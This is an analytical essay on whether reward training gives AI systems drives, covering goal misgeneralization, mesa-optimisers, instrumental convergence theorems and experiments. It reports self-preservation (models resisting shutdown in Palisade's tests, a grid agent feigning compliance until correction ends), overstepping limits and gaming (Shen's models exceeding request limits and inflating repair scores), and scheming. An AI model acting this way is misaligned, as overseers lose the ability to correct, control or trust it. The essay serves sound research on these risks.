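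AI Prospects also points out that rewards in this kind of training are changes to the weights and don't add up to a store of something valuable. The algorithm uses a reward to calculate an update, and the agent doesn't need to observe the reward. Some agents do, including Hung and colleagues', which receives its previous reward as an input, but the update formula works just as well without that input.

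AlphaZero fits Drexler's account. It has never done anything to arrange another match or prevent anyone from closing the program, so reward training can produce great ability without behaviour directed at the world outside the game. But AlphaZero can only make moves and receives no information about the computer it runs on, so this doesn't show that it would leave the outside world alone if it could affect it.

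AlphaZero is a poor guide to the goals a system might form by itself, because programmers supplied its search algorithm and the rule that a win is better than a loss.

A system trained on reward needn't adopt the reward as its goal, but it may still learn to pursue something that accompanied the reward during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first will go to the doors and the second to the furniture.

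Their lamp example is more troubling. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not from the button. But an agent that tries to press the button as often as possible behaves exactly like one that tries to light the lamp. Training selects agents by their behaviour, so it doesn't favour one over the other.

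### Agents that learned a different goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in video games, using agents that learned from reward and the images on screen. They looked for cases in which an agent stayed competent in a new situation but pursued something other than the reward. To distinguish these cases from incompetence, they asked whether assuming the agent had a goal predicted its behaviour better than describing it as a mechanism did, a comparison proposed in *Agents and Devices*.

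In CoinRun, an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and skilfully navigated to the end. Further tests suggested that the agent had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall beside the coin.

In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, although the reward had never distinguished colour from shape.

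The agent's behaviour in the third game, Keys and Chests, comes closest to a drive. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though it couldn't use the extra keys and collecting them delayed its reward.

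*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training does little to discourage an agent from valuing a means for its own sake. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake picks them up slightly too early but still opens chests, so it scores almost as well as an agent that cares only about chests. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, the same agent makes long detours for keys it can't use.

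This is better evidence of a drive than the locked ramps, because the agent kept collecting a resource that was no longer useful. A goal that began as instrumental came to work like a final one, with no human text about greed involved. But the tendency covered only one kind of object in one game, and a drive in the full sense would appear in many situations. The agent also couldn't have sought to preserve itself or gain power over people, because the game contained no way to do either.

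The CoinRun agent was much more likely to go for the coin when the coin was randomly placed in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find them elsewhere. This supports Drexler's view that agency of this kind depends on choices developers can change. But the change in training only replaced the agents' goal with a different one, the coin.

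### The comparison with appetites

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same thing to happen in far more capable systems. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the online companion to their book, compares training to the evolution of squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so natural selection gave squirrels an urge to hide nuts. A squirrel can act on that urge without knowing about winter or reproduction. Beavers also respond to a proxy. They plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have made silent.

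People evolved a taste for sugar because sweet food was usually nutritious. They kept the taste after learning about nutrition, and after factories began making sweet food that was bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will likewise give an AI whatever urges are easiest to produce and useful at the time, and that these urges will lead it to act in unexpected ways once it has more options.

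Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such substitutes might be efficient because they save an agent some reasoning. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chance of having children twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain. Likewise, an agent that already likes keys can spend its effort on finding them, without working out each time why they matter.

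Hubinger and colleagues, however, warn against relying too heavily on the comparison with evolution. Genes specify a brain only indirectly, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly. Early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw, but developers can make the thing they want to reward visible to the network. Developers can also add levels with the coin in a new place, and evolution never did anything comparable for sugar. The appetites illustrate how a process that selects for one thing can produce a desire for another, but they aren't evidence of how often training will do this.

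### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system was optimised for from what it optimises. A bottle cap, for example, was designed to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't trying to do so. They reserve "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, and it can produce a network that is also an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser.

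This definition concerns the inside of the network, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the CoinRun agent meets it. The agent may search for a route to the end of the level, or it may have a large collection of habits that usually lead there. The difference matters most in new situations, where habits may fail but a search can still find a way to the goal.

Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour search. In their simplified model, training has a total amount of effort P to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It can tune the network's habits for every situation, or it can build an ability to search, which the network then applies wherever it is needed. Building an ability of size x costs f(x), so the effort that reaches each situation is:

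(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose the total training effort, P, is 1,000, and each unit of search ability takes 10 units of that effort. With two kinds of situation, pure habit gives each one 1,000/2 = 500, while a search ability of 50 gives each one 500/2 + 50 = 300. With a hundred kinds, pure habit gives each one only 10, while the same search ability gives each one 500/100 + 50 = 55. In this example, search becomes worthwhile once there are more than ten kinds of situation.

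The model assumes that effort spent on habits and effort spent on search can be added together, and that situations have nothing in common. Neither assumption is quite true, and Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model. It still bears on the claim about superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to deal with an enormous number of situations (N). The training that would produce a superintelligence is therefore also the training most likely to produce a general ability to search for ways of reaching an outcome.

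The ability to search for ways to reach a goal could still serve whatever task someone sets. A general route-finder, for example, needs a destination but can be given a new one each time. This explanation of why training might build such a search doesn't settle whether its objective would be fixed.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that has to predict people may need to represent how they choose between options, and could reuse that computation to make its own choices. Removing human data would eliminate this route to a learned optimiser, but training on varied tasks would still favour one.

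### Which goals earn the highest scores

If a capable system did end up with one broad goal, some goals would serve it better in training than others. Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seeker" for a system whose goal is close to whatever training selects for. The essay describes several idealised kinds:

- One seeks reward in the current episode.
- Another seeks a high return for its current action, and doesn't care about other actions in the episode except as a means to that.
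- A third seeks influence over what the AI does in deployment, and will give up reward if that helps it to be the version that developers release.

An episode here means all the actions that share a reward, which may not be the same as one conversation. If a model does some work and then receives a separate reward for reporting its own mistakes, the report is a separate episode from the work. If several conversations contribute to one score, they are all one episode.

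Redwood Research contrasts fitness-seekers with schemers, which seek reward or deployment only as a means to some long-term goal. Both can score well in training, but a schemer also needs to work out that scoring well now will serve its goal later. This extra reasoning doesn't earn it any more reward, so training might gradually remove it and leave a system that simply seeks to score well. A collection of narrower drives could achieve the same score, and Redwood Research says it is "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise.

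These differences affect how easily people could detect such goals. In what Redwood Research calls an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a system control over its own weights and training inside an isolated computer. A system that cares only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even though this reveals its goal. A system that wants to be deployed should refuse. If developers keep training against the behaviour they can see, they may remove the first kind of system and be left with the second.

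A system might also seek reward for later episodes or for other copies of itself. Training can discourage this when episodes affect one another. For example, if several copies work on the same software and each is scored on its own part, a copy that stops to help another lowers its own score. If every episode is isolated, concern for later ones doesn't affect the score, so training does little to create or remove it. A model trained on human text may have learned the idea that all copies running under one name are the same AI, whereas a model trained without such text would have to get that idea from its tasks.

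Hubinger and colleagues use an example to show why it matters whether an agent's goal extends across episodes. An agent plays five episodes on a small grid. The developers reward it for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. They can change its weights after each of the first two episodes, but not after that. If it goes to B in the first episode, they correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and to B in the rest, it reaches B three times. An agent that cared only about the current episode would go to B in the first one.

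To behave this way, the agent must understand that training is selecting it for something, have some idea what that is, and expect the threat of correction to end. Human text about machine learning would supply most of this knowledge. A system trained without human text would have to infer it from its observations or the kinds of tasks it receives, and Hubinger and colleagues think it would be hard to discover by trial and error that training can stop.

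Removing human data could therefore delay this sort of calculation, and a system confined to theorems or board games might never become capable of it. But a superintelligence would by definition understand machine learning better than the people who trained it. If it had a goal that extended beyond the training episode, it could eventually work out what its training meant for that goal.

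## When a trained system's goals lead to instrumental goals

Reward training can leave a system steering towards an outcome even if it never learned from people. If the system can also work out what would help it reach that outcome, this reasoning may lead it to want and pursue other things, such as staying switched on.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, warned that systems with harmless goals could become harmful in this way. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, and repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

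1. A system has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. If the system is still running in the future, it can usually do something to make success more likely.
3. Resources, information and better reasoning usually help too. So does keeping the goal unchanged, because a system with a new goal would stop working towards the old one.
4. All this holds for a wide range of final goals.
5. The more intelligent a system is, the more likely it is to notice what would help and act accordingly.
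6. Therefore, intelligent systems with very different final goals are likely to seek survival, resources and the rest, unless the costs are too high.

None of these steps involves biology, ancestry or human text. Bostrom would expect an alien to care about food, injury and its young because it would have evolved, but he thinks an AI need not care about any of them for their own sake. He gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It wouldn't value its survival for its own sake, but it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then calculate fewer decimals.

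Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom found the word misleading. He pointed out that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, without having a drive to do so. Likewise, the pi calculator would resist being switched off only as long as that would interfere with calculating the decimals.

Bostrom also thinks that, for software, keeping a goal can matter more than keeping a particular copy running. A theorem prover that wanted as many theorems proved as possible would lose nothing if its operators replaced it with a faster prover that had the same goal. But it would have a reason to resist if they tried to retrain it for chemistry.

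### Acting on a goal and reasoning about one

In his essay for AI Prospects, Drexler accepts the argument only for systems that act on final goals, not for systems that merely reason about them. He thinks many discussions omit this condition.

A language model can write a convincing plan for a paperclip-making machine to avoid being shut down without trying to avoid shutdown itself. It can also write a plan for shutting the machine down if that is the next request.

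Drexler's condition supports the claim that a superintelligence could want nothing only if wanting nothing means pursuing no outcomes at all. Instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect such a system to protect itself, however intelligent it is. But a system can lack drives of its own and still pursue outcomes that training or a user gave it, and instrumental convergence may then apply.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

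A small example shows why so many goals might favour survival. A system can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of three others. We don't know what it wants, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, ignoring ties. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of being the best. Shutting down is the right choice only if its outcome is the best, so:

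probability that staying on is best = 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4

If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99/100. In either case, the system stays on because the outcome it wants most is probably one it can reach only while running, not because it values being on.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The system has preferences and always acts on them correctly.
- Before we learn anything about its preferences, every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite.
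- While it is on, it can bring about any of the three outcomes with certainty and at no cost.
- One outcome for "off" and three for "on" is a sensible way to divide up the future. Somebody who divided it differently would get a different fraction.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved much more general results. Their agents move between states, each of which carries a reward, and follow an optimal policy, meaning one that collects the highest possible discounted return. They define the power of a state s as:

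POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s, γ) is the best return the agent can get starting from s. The average runs over many possible reward functions, so a state gives an agent power if it is a good starting point for many goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

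Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. If an agent can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The proofs rely on symmetry. In the example with four outcomes, if a set of values makes shutting down best, swapping the value of shutdown with that of any other outcome makes staying on best. There are three possible swaps, so for every set of values that favours shutdown, three favour staying on. Turner and colleagues show that something similar happens whenever the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another. They conclude that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

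Turner and colleagues cite Zador and LeCun's essay among those suggesting that fears about power-seeking machines come from treating machines like people. Their theorems are a good answer to that suggestion, because the tendency to seek power comes from the layout of the environment and would be the same for any optimal agent, evolved or not. The tendency does require the agent to look ahead. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next state's reward counts, so if the possible next states have identically distributed rewards, having more options later makes no difference.

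However, the theorems are based on counting possible goals and assume a perfect policy, while a trained system's goal is not chosen at random and its policy is not perfect. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies, though Turner has also argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the theoretical results describe tendencies across many possible goals and prove nothing about any particular agent. Only experiments can settle whether today's most advanced models represent shutdown as undesirable, which is still unknown.

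### Goals that fit the training rewards

Training rules out many goals, because a system that had them would have behaved differently. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether most of the remaining goals still favour avoiding shutdown. They assume that an agent learns some goal, which may not be the reward. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been the best possible. For CoinRun, the set includes reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end.

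Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a situation that never came up in training, where one action shuts it down and all the others keep it running. We can't tell from its behaviour in training how it values the states that lie ahead, so swapping the values of any two of them gives another goal that fits the training equally well.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for a one-time reward of 10 or stay on in a state that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 in total, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying on is worth 10 × 10 = 100 and shutting down only 0.5, so the agent stays on.

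If the agent can keep returning to any of n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n possible swaps. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent will avoid shutdown for n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. With three such states, the fraction is 3/4, as in the simple example. A higher discount factor can increase the number of states that count.

They list six simplifications:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
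- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount factor is high.
- The new situation never leads back to a state the agent visited in training.

Some of these assumptions make staying on look better than it might be. If no state has a negative reward, running longer never lowers the agent's total reward. A small penalty for every step would give some agents a reason to shut down as soon as they had finished.

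The condition that the agent never returns to familiar states is also strange for a theorem prover, because it means the prover would never see another theorem. A prover that could return to its usual work would have a good reason to stay switched on if it wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, but no reason if it wanted only to finish the last problem.

### When more power is worth having

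*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops the discounted rewards that earlier theorems relied on. Its agents have preferences over final outcomes and choose whatever gives the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

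In a simplified case with only two outcomes, A and B, one path lets an agent set the probability of A anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent, and a second path lets it choose anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent. An agent that wants A will take the second path. An agent that wants B can get it for certain on either path, so it chooses at random. If the two preferences are equally common, three quarters of agents will choose the second path, which gives more power. If the first path offered only 10 to 60 per cent, every agent with a preference would choose the second.

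Survival fits this account because an agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, while one that survives could get roughly the same result by doing nothing and usually has other options too. Tarsney adds that free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may not be clear which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can settle every such case without some knowledge of the agent's goals. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A second option lets it give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of that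 outcome. An agent that only wants to get one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

A system that wants its proof accepted and regards everything else as failure is like the agent that cares about only one outcome. Tarsney's account suggests the system would especially value whatever made acceptance more likely.

Tarsney's results are more informative about an agent that could gain almost complete control, since it could then bring about nearly any outcome it wanted. In a world with many powerful agents, seeking power might have such large risks or downsides that the theory would predict very little. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each has complete power over the topping because the others would go along with any suggestion.

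Tarsney excludes agents that value all outcomes equally, because such a system would have no final goals and would hardly count as an agent. A superintelligence that pursued no outcomes would fall outside his theorems, so they can't rule it out.

### A more sceptical calculation

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses similar methods and finds much less convergence. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

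Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources without giving up much. Gallow answers that how much a system gives up depends on what it wants, so we can't assume that a more intelligent system gives up less. This is a fair point, but some goals determine how much is given up. Suppose an AI wants as many decimals of pi as possible and can spend an hour acquiring computers that double its speed. It loses an hour's worth of decimals, recovers them in the next hour and is ahead from then on. But if it wants to spend its time calculating, it may not want to stop even for an hour. A theorem prover might want proofs to exist, or it might just want to be proving things, and these goals would give it different reasons to acquire computers.

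Gallow also shows that an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one act as the other in any single decision between two acts. The earlier figure of 3/4 is higher because a system that stays on in that example then chooses among three outcomes. If chance picked the outcome instead, staying on would have no advantage, as long as values above and below the average were equally likely. The average of the three random values would then be as likely to fall below the value of shutdown as above it.

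When agents make several decisions in sequence, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave them more choices later and, as Bostrom predicted, towards keeping their present desires. But he denies that having more choices is the same as having power, and he doesn't think an agent with random desires is more likely than not to protect its own survival.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets an agent care about which choice it made and everything that followed, so being off and being on but idle are different outcomes. Tarsney treats them as roughly the same in the argument for survival. Gallow's description is more realistic, since an agent could care about almost anything. But it also allows many odd desires, such as a preference for being switched off on a particular day, and training probably would not produce many of those.

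### Which goals a checked problem could teach

All these calculations assume that goals are random in some way, but developers don't choose goals at random. Gallow acknowledges that training a system for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, but sets the question aside. Tarsney likewise says he has given no reason to think real AI systems' goals will be anything close to random. He also reports the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that the theorems about reinforcement learning don't establish what their authors claim and give little support to fears of catastrophe.

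Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by keeping only goals that fit the training. But they still assume that training picks at random among those goals, and the CoinRun experiments suggest otherwise. The agents usually learned to move right, rather than learning one of the many stranger goals that would have produced the same behaviour.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training which strongly optimises increasingly autonomous systems favours behaviour that keeps open more ways to get a high score, such as continuing to function and resisting control. Their argument is more plausible for long tasks that somebody might interrupt than for separate problems.

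It is more useful to ask which goals could fit a particular kind of training. Suppose a system learns entirely from formal mathematics. In each episode it receives one statement and tries to prove it before time runs out, and a program gives it a reward of 1 for a valid proof. At least five goals would fit those rewards:

| Goal | Would staying on after the episode help? | Would more computing power help? |
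|---|---|---|
| Prove the current statement before time runs out | No | Yes, if the system could get it in time |
| Have the checker accept the current answer before time runs out | No | Yes, if the system could get it in time, but a fault in the checker might help more |
| Prove the current statement, however long it takes | Yes, until it finds a proof | Yes, especially if the statement is very hard |
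| Prove as many statements as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the recorded score high | Yes, if somebody might change the record | Yes, if it helped to protect the record |

During training, all five goals would lead the system to look for a valid proof, if the checker had no faults and the system couldn't affect anything outside the episode. Three of them would give it some reason to stay on afterwards. This doesn't mean it has a three in five chance of resisting shutdown, because the goals may not be equally likely and there could be others. A system might also solve problems through a large collection of habits, without any of these goals.

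Nothing in the table depends on human data, although a prover trained only on formulas might have no information indicating that anyone could switch it off.

### Goals that end with the answer

If a system's goal concerns only its present answer, it has no reason to survive once it has answered. Bostrom's argument allows for this, since he assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its reasoning or stockpile resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

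Bostrom doubts that limiting how much a system wants would always limit what it does. An AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded. It might check them again, then acquire more resources to check once more. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure after counting, and each further check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the next by 0.09 and the next by 0.009. The gain never reaches zero, so the AI keeps checking if checking has no drawback and it has nothing better to do.

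Bostrom recognises that this depends on checking having no relevant downside. If each check lowered the AI's chance of success by as much as a tenth of a percentage point, it would make the first check and then stop. A deadline works even better, because if a prover's only goal is for the checker to accept its answer by noon, nothing it does after noon can help.

Until the deadline, however, the system still has a reason to keep running. The AI in Gallow's example doesn't need more resources to fetch the milk, but it won't deliver any if someone switches it off on the way to the shop. This reason lasts a minute for a prover that works on each problem for a minute, and a year for a system conducting a year of research.

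A goal can also be limited to a single answer without being limited in time. Turner and colleagues recall an example from Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, in which an agent sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to help. The agent wants only one proof, but it has no deadline and doesn't care what the work destroys.

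The objection is therefore a good one if the system's goals have a short time limit. Training on separate problems is compatible with such goals, but it doesn't rule out longer-lasting ones, which would earn the same reward. The continuous streams of experience that Silver and Sutton favour would make short-term goals less likely, because a stream has no regular endpoint where the system's goals could stop.

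### Many limited goals

Most of the theorems assume that an agent tries to maximize one measure of success. Real systems may have many goals, each satisfied by something modest. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits rather than maximizing one number. Heylighen concludes that the frame problem also rules out instrumental convergence, because there are too many possibilities for any physical computer to work out a complete measure of value.

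That conclusion seems too strong, because a system could learn that it needs to be running to finish most tasks without first calculating the value of every possible future. A chess program can't calculate every possible game either, but it still learns that having more pieces usually helps.

Omohundro argues instead that systems able to improve themselves will clarify their goals and turn them into a single utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome. A common argument for this is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss, so training or competition would weed such agents out. Tarsney assumes utility functions in his own model but doubts this argument. Bostrom makes a related point about inconsistent beliefs, which a clever bookmaker could exploit. An agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses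 to bet, has little reason to correct them.

It isn't clear, then, that a capable system would have to combine its goals into one. But having many limited goals doesn't remove the reason to survive. A system that keeps a laboratory at the right temperature, its supplies in stock and its instruments working must keep running to do any of these things. It has less reason to gather resources without limit, because extra resources add little once these conditions are met.

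For a system trained on checked problems, it matters most whether any goal stays active between tasks. The system could adopt the goal of proving a statement when someone asks, then drop that goal once the checker accepts the proof. It might do this for thousands of statements without ever having the goal of proving as many as it can. Such a system could have good reasons to avoid interruption while working, but it would have no reason to object to being switched off between requests.

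## What language models trained on verifiable tasks have done

All the language models in the following studies learned from human text before their reward training. When one of them cheats or resists being switched off, it may be imitating people or fictional machines, or repeating something that earned a high score in training. Reward training could also have made an imitated habit more common. In some tests, the instructions explain the behaviour, because the person who wrote them more or less requested it.

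If researchers test a model before and after reinforcement learning (RL) and a behaviour becomes more common, RL contributed to it, even if the behaviour first came from text. If the behaviour stops when someone rewords the instructions, it probably isn't a drive that the model carries across situations. Comparing two unrelated models is less informative, because they may differ in their data, size and design as well as in how much RL they received.

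### Reward from checkers and reward from people

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, asked whether RL makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They compared models trained directly by RL, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained by RL on people's ratings. They expected more instrumental behaviour from the directly trained models, because direct RL optimises goal-directed behaviour. In one case, a model whose task was to make money began copying itself.

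The InstrumentalEval test gives a language model 76 tasks covering six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share people's aims, and deceiving people. The model writes a response to each task, and a second language model judges whether the response shows the behaviour being tested.

Some of the tasks invite secrecy or deception. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reproduces one in which an AI is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt. The AI must describe its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". In another, the AI must report on a delayed project to a boss who cares only about results and may replace it. A model that answers with a secret plan or a misleading report may only be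 doing what the prompt seems to call for.

A reading group raised this objection in its notes on *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer and Instrumental Goals*. It also pointed out that He and colleagues trained no models themselves, so they couldn't hold everything else constant. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o, but the group had no firm evidence that the two were comparable. It thought the only sound comparison was between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek has said it built R1 from V3.

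The group still took the results seriously because the models trained directly by RL had consistently higher rates of instrumental behaviour. This is only weak evidence that RL was a source of the behaviour, since many other differences between the models could have contributed.

### One model at sixteen points in its training

Alparslan and colleagues avoided most of these differences by giving the 76 tasks to one model at sixteen points in its training. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with seven billion weights, because its developers had published versions from throughout training. After pretraining, the developers trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by RL with verifiable rewards.

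| Point in training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After the example answers | 25% |
| After the pairs of answers | 38% |
| 200 steps into RL | 46% |
| 800 steps into RL | 22% |
| End of RL | 12% |

Most of the rise came before RL with verifiable rewards began. The further rise from 38 to 46 per cent is a difference of six responses. The versions tested just before and just after the peak scored 34 and 38 per cent, so the peak may be due to chance.

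The later fall is better supported. Between the training on example answers and the end of RL, the model stopped giving instrumental responses on thirteen tasks and started giving them on three. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for this difference, but all are below 0.05. The rate also fell in a larger OLMo model, with 32 billion weights, from 36 to 22 per cent.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training a model on mathematical answers and programs that can be checked gives it little direct incentive to gather resources, preserve itself or deceive anyone. If they are right, the instrumental responses originated in earlier training, and RL on short problems made them rarer. This is evidence against the view that any RL will give a model drives.

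But the scores depend heavily on the judge. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 69 per cent of the responses on average, and on only 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also stopped each response at 1,024 tokens, so if RL had taught the model to reason for longer, some of the later responses may have ended before it reached a plan. InstrumentalEval also doesn't test what a model does when it has tools, and a model that writes fewer sinister plans may still act on one.

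### Training that pays for breaking rules

Most maths problems offer nothing to a model that breaks a rule. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which rule-breaking pays. The instructions state the rules, and a program records every violation without preventing it. The model can always complete the task honestly, but some way of breaking the rules earns more:

best reward within the rules < best reward outside the rules

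In one task, the model must complete jobs using local computing and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The service keeps answering past the limit, so a model that exceeds it gets more done. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, by rewarding it only for completed work.

In 6 of 48 attempts before this training, the model broke the rule and earned more than any honest attempt could. Afterwards, it did so in 34 of 48. The amount of real work it did also rose, from 0.68 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, so someone who looked only at the output would have thought the model had improved.

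In a second task, the model had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked. Training raised the reported score almost to its maximum, but the model did less actual repair.

Shen compared the same model before and after training on a known reward, so these results clearly point to RL as the cause. In some cases, the trained model also committed violations where the starting model had committed none in any recorded attempt. Shen cites earlier studies that found this kind of misbehaviour in the environments companies use to train their products.

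Few real training sets would reward rule-breaking in every task, so Shen also tried mixtures. When a quarter of the tasks rewarded it, the model at first broke the rule for profit in 19 per cent of attempts, compared with 81 per cent for a model trained entirely on such tasks. But with more training on the same mixture, the rate reached 97.9 per cent.

The cheating sometimes carried over to new kinds of task. A model trained on two resource tasks later submitted a data analysis that used test answers the rules prohibited. Another, trained only on the software task, cheated in 68 per cent of its attempts at a set of 25 games and puzzles, compared with 32 per cent for the starting model. Shen presents those 25 as illustrations, so the percentages may not hold for a wider selection.

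It was possible to train the habit away, or at least to avoid creating it. Shen subtracted a penalty, λ, from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule. Honesty becomes the best policy when:

λ > best reward outside the rules − best reward within the rules

If the best honest attempt earns 0.7 and the best dishonest one earns 1, for example, any penalty above 0.3 makes the honest attempt score higher. Shen used a penalty of 1. A model trained with it from the beginning committed no profitable violations in 48 attempts at the task with the allowance. When the instructions permitted more requests, it used them and did more work than the starting model. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules removed only some of the violations.

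The trained model therefore hadn't learned a fixed tendency to pursue requests, the way the agent in Keys and Chests had learned to pursue keys. It pursued whatever was rewarded. A system trained without human data could learn the same behaviour, though it couldn't read the rule it was breaking.

OLMo's training and Shen's seem to have had opposite effects, but only Shen's gave the model a use for extra resources. Shen doesn't know whether the effect grows with model size and thinks stronger models may break fewer rules to begin with.

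### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiments on resisting shutdown come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Palisade gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to work through. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would switch it off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

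The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of attempts. When Palisade told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Even after Palisade told Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction had priority over any other, it resisted in 2 per cent of attempts.

A write-up by one of the company's research teams, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve a wish to survive. The user had asked the models to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible, without making clear which mattered more. The team tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 attempts for each version of the experiment:

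| Version | Attempts in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No warning before the shutdown message | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown message and require compliance | 84% |
| Instructions also put shutdown above every other instruction | 100% |
| As above, but the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| No warning, but shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

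The 7 per cent in the first row overstates the model's resistance, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in answers early or save them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time they were given the clearest instructions, and every time the shutdown came after the task, in 500 attempts each.

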